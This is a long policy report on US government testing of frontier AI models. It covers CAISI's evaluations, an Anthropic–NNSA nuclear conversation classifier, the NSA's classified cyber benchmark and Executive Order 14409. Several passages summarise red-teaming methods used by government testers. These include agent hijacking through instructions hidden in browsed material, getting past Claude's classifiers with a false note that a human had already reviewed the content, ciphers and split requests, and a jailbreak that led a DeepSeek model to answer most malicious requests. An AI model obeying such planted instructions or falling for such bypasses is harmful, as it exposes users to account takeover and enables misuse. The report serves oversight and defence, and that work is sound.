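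On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* only outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. They should lead to "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand how American AI compares with foreign AI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

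Neither announcement names Meta, and no other developer seems to have signed between May and early December.

### How an evaluation runs

Developers usually give the testers more than one version of a model, and NIST says they frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. A useful test requires these versions. For example, CAISI might want to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the public version refuses every question, the testers learn that the refusals work today, but not what would happen if someone found a way around them. They therefore ask an unprotected version the same questions and score its answers. They also attack the protected version to see how much effort it takes to get those answers.

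Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this testing from the developer's side. The company gave government testers a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully guarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and which requests its policy prohibited. Testers could also see the scores that its classifiers gave to each attempt, so they could tell when a failed attack had come close, which an ordinary attacker can't. In busy periods the two sides were in daily contact. Anthropic describes its work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute together, so it isn't always clear which of them received what.

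CAISI tests cyber abilities with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. Biology tests tend to use expert-written questions about laboratory work. The centre and its British counterpart covered both subjects in joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, published in late 2024.

CAISI developed a newer test for chemistry, called DualChem, with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, where the same method could produce something useful or something harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The models often identified a question's potential danger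 but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The scores measure how often a model answers correctly, which is only a rough guide to how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it convenes. When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members came from the Pentagon (including the CDAO and the NSA), the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in a test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides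 what to change.

### Knowledge that the labs lack

Anthropic says government testers bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Labs need this help more on some subjects than others.

The Commerce Department needs the most help testing models on nuclear weapons, because many of the correct answers are classified. Even a list of good test questions may be secret, since it would show which details matter for building a bomb.

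The labs employ skilled cybersecurity staff who can test many of a model's abilities without help. But the NSA knows how particular foreign intelligence services break into networks, and may know of unpublished software flaws. If a model rediscovered one of those methods, a company's testers might not realise how serious it was.

The government's advantage over AI developers is probably smallest in biology, because much of the science is in journals and developers can hire biologists. But officials know more about past state weapons programmes, including where they got stuck, which helps testers concentrate on the steps where a model's advice would make the most difference.

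Some of this work has to take place in a secure facility. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", though NIST says only that the agreements support such testing. Wherever the tests happen, secrecy makes feedback harder, because an evaluator who finds that a model contains classified information may be unable to tell the engineers who could fix it.

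### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of the model in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about reactors, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, they kept the list at a classification level that let the company's staff read it.

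Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' chats, so the company generated artificial prompts to test the classifier, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

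In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all queries correctly.

These figures are good, but the test was unusual because about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been about weapons. All of the errors were missed weapons queries, and they made up 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries and 3.8 per cent of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). In a set of 300, only about 80 prompts would have been harmless. By a common statistical rule of thumb, seeing no false alarms in 80 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

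In real use, nearly everyone who asks about nuclear matters is harmless, so even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. If ten in a million conversations on nuclear subjects came from people who want to build a weapon, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of them. But if it also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, someone would have to find those nine or ten among about 1,000 false alarms.

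The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those chats. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. The company has not given detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

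Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model cannot repeat a secret it never learned, but it might still help by collecting scattered public facts or spotting an error in someone's design. The NNSA's testers spent a year finding out how far Claude could do this, but their results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger the classifier guards against is serious or remote.

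The tool has another use even if Khlaaf is right about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes how hard it is for a company to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb. A tool that separates them reasonably well lets a developer refuse fewer requests, which helps students of nuclear engineering. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that its competitors could build something similar with the NNSA.

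The partnership depended on goodwill between a lab and a security agency, and that goodwill proved fragile. It is unclear whether the NNSA's stop-work orders during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon affected work on the classifier.

### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude

CAISI's best-documented work on an American product concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in July 2025. They first thought that other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working.

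The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the weaknesses. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The testing was a success, but it found the flaws after release. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but CAISI attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers were using a vulnerable product for a time. CAISI might have found the flaws sooner with a longer period of early access, but OpenAI would have had to launch later or invite CAISI earlier.

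Anthropic's account describes a variety of attacks but gives no success rates. Government testers tested the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into innocent-looking pieces. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching the vulnerability. The testers also built a program that strengthened weak attacks by automatically trying variations.

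The public has to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for the details of CAISI's tests of their models. Both companies chose what to publish, and both had reason to present the partnership as a success. CAISI itself published little about this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

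### DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI has been much more open about its tests of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers release their model weights, so CAISI can download a model, run it on rented computers and publish the results without asking permission. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed it to do so.

The first report appeared in September 2025 and compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The differences in security were far larger, with agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.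 In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get past the safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The hijacking result matters most to an ordinary business, because a hijacked agent harms whoever is using it. The 94 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, since anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards anyway.

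The 2025 report found that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and Lutnick greeted it by saying that "American AI dominates". His response gave reason to wonder whether CAISI would publish anything less flattering, but it later did. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that the new Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

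The 2026 report's measurements are also more careful. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
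| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving any given task are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek would solve one time in five,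 GPT-5.5 would succeed about three times in four.

DeepSeek's own figures put its model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference may be partly because public test questions find their way into training data, while PortBench is private. But PortBench also separates the two American models by 18 points, so it may just be a harder test. The eight-month figure depends on the choice of tests and on the decision to weight five subjects equally. Science and mathematics alone would show little or no gap with Opus 4.6.

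CAISI had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber abilities. Both models scored 40 per cent on one cyber test, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and DeepSeek 36.7, a gap that is hard to call modest. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

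### No veto, little money and fewer reports

A developer that has signed an agreement still controls much of what CAISI can learn, because it decides which model to send, when to send it and how many of the safeguards to remove. Early access can lapse even after a close partnership, as it did in September 2026 when Anthropic kept a new Claude model from the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The British testers can still find problems later, but they missed the period in which Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards. The decision did not concern CAISI, but CAISI's access is equally voluntary.

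CAISI also cannot delay a release. If it found something alarming the day before a launch, it could only warn the company and other agencies. Executive Order 14409 gave it no further power.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described CAISI as being in poor shape in November 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have also left. Testers who understand both machine learning and weapons science are hard to replace, and CAISI competes for them with the companies whose models it tests.

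The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. It did issue ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents during AI training and testing, written with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. DualChem came out the same month. But a hospital or a bank can't learn from general guidance whether a particular model is safe to use. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a working attack that nobody has fixed, but they don't explain why CAISI could publish in 2025 and then had to stop.

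Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If CAISI were still publishing, outsiders could compare its findings with those of other testers and more easily tell which view is right.

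Some of the difficulty is technical and would affect a better-funded agency too. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Scores also depend on the tools and computing budget testers allow. CAISI acknowledges that it gets lower scores than other evaluators on one software benchmark, probably for this reason. With only a short time to test a new model, it could easily underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve.

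### What the companies offer a weak agency

Supporters of the voluntary system say that companies tell CAISI more because it can't punish them. Anthropic gave CAISI unprotected models, lists of known vulnerabilities and the live scores of its classifiers. A company dealing with a regulator might have its lawyers check such material first, and might send only what the law required. OpenAI argues that continuing work with testers can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch, and the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent supports this. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right body for this kind of voluntary work.

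This is a serious argument, and the published cases support it, but they all involve flaws that the company could fix without losing much. None shows what a developer would do if CAISI found a problem that called for months of delay while a competitor was about to launch. Companies can also be frank with an agency that has legal powers. Aviation has both mandatory inspections and confidential schemes in which pilots report their own mistakes, and a law could likewise set a minimum for AI testing while leaving companies free to share more.

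Voluntary cooperation also depends on who sees the test results. The Pentagon belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, so after Anthropic's experience a lab might hesitate to show Commerce how its model misbehaves, in case the military uses the findings in a contract dispute. CAISI could reassure developers with a written rule that other agencies may use test results to protect the public but not to gain leverage in negotiations.

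### Bills on CAISI and compulsory testing

Congress has considered giving the centre a firmer legal basis. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have established a similar centre in law while keeping its work with companies voluntary, but neither passed. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, and could require it to publish a summary of each evaluation. It would not guarantee a budget, which Congress has to approve separately. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

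Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would make developers of the most advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would let the department demand materials including model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill required companies to take part in the programme but not to achieve a particular result.

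The Energy Department has an advantage as a tester because it already has secure laboratories and nuclear secrets. But the senators' bill would start a new programme, while CAISI already has agreements with five developers and experience of testing their products. If the government held copies of the model weights, foreign spies would also have another place to steal them from. Testing was still voluntary in November 2026, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first.

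The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, help to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. CAISI could use them when it has too few staff. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, speaking to the Associated Press, wondered what role is left for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Using the centres would partly answer his question, because evaluators hired by a company work on its terms and the company can dismiss them.

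The government also has some leverage as a customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when agencies buy models through USAi, a shared federal platform. An agency could refuse to buy a model until CAISI had tested it, much as the Pentagon could demand test scores before installing an update. This would not need a new law and would give developers without a CAISI agreement a commercial reason to sign one, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to everyone else.

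## The NSA's classified benchmark and early access to models

CAISI looks for several kinds of danger in the models that developers send it. Trump's June 2026 order set up a scheme that covers only hacking, and the NSA makes its main decision. He signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced a model that had found flaws in much of the world's most widely used software.

### Mythos and the postponed signing

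On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to a program's own developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

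Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound powerful, but British government testers also found a large improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step takeover of an entire simulated company network, which no model had done before. The network had no security staff or monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could do the same to a well-defended bank.

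Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Some federal agencies asked whether they could use it too, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA already had access by 19 April, two sources told Axios, although its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

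At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to about 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials cited security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. A customer might raise the second objection, since more users could mean slower service for the agencies. That objection seems not to have held for long, because Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* put the number of organisations with access at 150 by early June.

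Meanwhile, officials were working on general rules. In late April, the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups and discussed making the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have made vetting mandatory for developers.

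By May the draft made participation voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days' access to a model, though some in the industry wanted 14. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had advised him on AI, reportedly led the opposition. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, which Sacks said would let the labs take part "without delaying new model releases". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, similarly notes that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

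The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes from the May draft: the shorter period and a formal role for the Commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger argument, because nearly the same document became policy.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA) to build the scheme within 60 days. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce secretary (through the head of NIST).

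Under Section 3(a), these officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, that phrase means the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists and others take it to include deciding whether each model is covered. This is probably what the drafters meant, since they name nobody else to make that decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA. Although NIST, which houses CAISI, has a say in how the scheme works, the director is not required to consult it about which models are covered.

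Neither the test nor the threshold is public. If the test resembles the British one, the threshold might be a success rate on simulated attacks, and someone would have to decide how many attempts to run. Mythos took over the test network in 3 of 10 attempts, but by a standard statistical calculation its true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the threshold were 30 per cent, ten attempts could not reliably show whether the model was above it. A hundred attempts with the same success rate would narrow the range to roughly 21 to 40 per cent, at ten times the cost.

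Earlier rules used a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to apply because a developer can calculate it before it starts. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵ (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a stronger model with less computing, and cheap additional training can change what a finished model can do. The NSA's approach measures the ability that matters, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it has paid to build it.

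The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House's *Fact Sheet* seems to suggest broader access, describing a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", as if labs could run the tests themselves.

Under Section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This period comes before a preview for selected organisations. The order sets no length for that preview, and the public release may come later still. Many news reports shorten the provision to 30 days before release.

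The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no eligibility criteria and no rule for settling disagreements. It also leaves the protections for a developer's secrets to the framework. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* predicts hard negotiation over trade secrets, model weights and who would receive them.

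Section 3(c) bars officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The restriction applies only to Section 3 and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company would struggle to sue based on 3(c) alone.

### Kestrel, an imaginary model

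Suppose an American lab finishes Kestrel, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws, and wants to release it in two months.

1. The lab can ask the government whether Kestrel is covered, or it can stay silent. If it asks, officials have no deadline in the order for answering and can keep the scores to themselves.
2. If the lab provides access, the NSA tests Kestrel and the director decides. The lab cannot refuse the label, and the order offers no appeal. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute put it in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. If the lab stays away, the NSA would probably have to wait until Kestrel was on sale before it could test it, which is too late for an early look.
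3. Once Kestrel is covered, the lab can offer 30 days, a week or nothing. Either side can walk away if they cannot agree on terms, such as whether the weights leave the lab's own computers.
4. They then choose partners. They might agree on a bank and a water utility, but officials might object to a foreign telephone company. The lab can drop that company, or leave the scheme and pick its own partners, as Anthropic did in April. Any organisation they invite can also say no.
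5. The lab releases Kestrel on a date it chooses. Officials can ask it to wait, but they have no permit under this order to withhold.

The lab can therefore withdraw at every stage except the labelling, which carries no penalty under the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. That concern is fair on the order's text alone, but by the time the report was published in July, the government had already used a separate power to take an American model off the market.

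### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

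On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then cited three sources who said the administration did not plan to publish it. Accounts of the meeting differ. Forlini (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and "a variety of smaller companies", and was unsure whether the text was final (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Two days later Nolan (2026) wrote that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement, but a source told her that only a handful had been in the room when officials discussed it (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

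Nolan's sources describe a framework for closed models that are state of the art and present a national-security risk, though they said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies would review them in high-security environments that log all access. One reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule would address the harm a lab can cause by using an unreleased model internally, which most proposals miss. But the phrase could also mean that only a few people may handle the copy under review, which would fit the order's call for protection against insiders.

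The exclusion of open models seems well supported, although the evidence is reporting and not a published text. Nolan's sources said that open-weight models appeared to be outside the framework. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* states outright that the White House told major developers in August that these models were excluded. According to Semafor's *View*, people familiar with the plan also told Politico that it would exempt cheaper models and cover only American developers' top products.

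Leaving out open models is odd from a security point of view. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights already downloaded. Early access is therefore more useful for an open model. Officials may have reasoned that the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would not volunteer for an NSA test. That would explain leaving out DeepSeek, but it is a weaker reason to leave out a willing American developer.

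Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event that "we want access to all the models". Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service its developer controls, installing a copy on government computers or obtaining a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant or whether any developer had supplied a model through the new scheme. But his remark shows that the agency is interested in more than the few models above its threshold.

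### Fable, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. Foreign citizens could no longer use them, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public altogether, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. The shutdown lasted nineteen days according to De Mooy and two weeks according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models returned.

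Commerce imposed the suspension under a different law, before the Section 3 process existed. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because it limits only Section 3. Other labs may have cared less about the legal distinction than about the result, since they had just seen the government shut down a leading commercial product within days.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 series, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of "trusted partners" and said it was doing so at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them.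 On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models the next day.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of the new policy changing a release. OpenAI followed the order's sequence (a preview for officials, then trusted partners, then the public) more than a month before the framework was complete. Given Altman's complaint, the company probably would not have done this without the policy. The delay lasted only 13 days, and no published evidence shows whether partners used the time to fix anything important.

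The evidence on other models is weaker. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but this does not show that officials affected the date. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, but staging by itself is weak evidence of government pressure because a lab can have its own safety reasons for it. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview before there was any order to comply with.

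The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government now runs a licensing system in all but name. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls it a "de facto licensing regime", so the complaint isn't confined to Trump's usual opponents. They are right that a request carries more weight when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. Still, one request that a company accepted and one use of export controls are little evidence of a system. A licence would at least come with published conditions and usually a right of appeal. OpenAI had neither, and other labs could not learn from the GPT-5.6 case what would satisfy officials next time.

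The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. This would formally add to the president's powers, but developers would be better off than they are now because they could challenge the decision.

### What has to stay secret

Classifying the benchmark itself makes sense because a lab that had the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid the label. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them which methods of attack the NSA considers most dangerous and perhaps which ones it uses. According to Semafor's column, early knowledge of a model's abilities also has military value that the government would want to keep private.

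These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review may last or who can become a trusted partner would tell an attacker very little. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls, under which the government has for decades published thresholds for products such as encryption software and computer hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The White House has been open about a separate accord with six AI companies, and in December it announced dates by which they should hire outside auditors and have board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

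Semafor's charitable explanation for the secrecy is that there may not be much to hide yet. Nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and officials may not want to publish rules they expect to rewrite. But rules are easiest for outsiders to improve while they are unfinished. Secrecy also removes the main check on the reviewers' competence. This matters more because the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its own reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

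Smaller labs have a more immediate problem. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Labs that haven't read the rules must guess at them when planning a launch, which puts them at a disadvantage to labs that have. Customers may also come to prefer closed models that they think the government has approved. Others told Nolan that being left out could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on whether large buyers, such as banks and federal agencies, start asking for proof of a review. WilmerHale thinks the order's provisions may well appear in contracts over time.

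The choice of trusted partners could damage competition more than the review does. A company with early access to a model like Mythos can fix its software while rivals wait. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have been approved, with no published criteria. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican Party gets early access before an election and the Democrats do not. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had. Allied governments are also waiting to learn whether they can be partners.

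The government could adopt clearer rules without revealing any test questions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a rule might admit any company that maintains software for hospitals and can keep the model secure. Officials could still reject applicants, but would have to apply a known standard. De Mooy would go further by requiring written reasons for each decision, allowing appeals to another authority and letting a model go ahead when the review period runs out. She would also have the government publish yearly totals of the models it reviewed and the results.

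The administration has faced pressure to publish the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to release the text, and some senators wrote to the administration for information. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

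### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool, because it hacks foreign networks as part of its mission. Its staff and buildings already meet the requirements for classified work. A civilian agency starting from nothing would take years to match the NSA's expertise and facilities.

The same experience gives the NSA a stake in what it tests. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When a model finds a serious flaw in common software, the agency can tell the software's maker, making its users safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy.

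The agency has faced this choice before. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned the company only after losing control of its own hacking tool. In 2017 others used the leaked tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Officials from several agencies now weigh which flaws the government should disclose, mostly in secret, but a model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks could overwhelm them.

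Under Section 3, the NSA could have a covered model for up to 30 days before the hospitals and software companies that need to defend themselves. The order does not restrict the agency to testing during that time. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on use and leaves the details to the framework, which outsiders cannot read. If the terms allow operational use, the NSA could also use the model for espionage before those defenders have it. The government may think that worthwhile, but a lab should know whether it is agreeing to intelligence use as well as safety testing.

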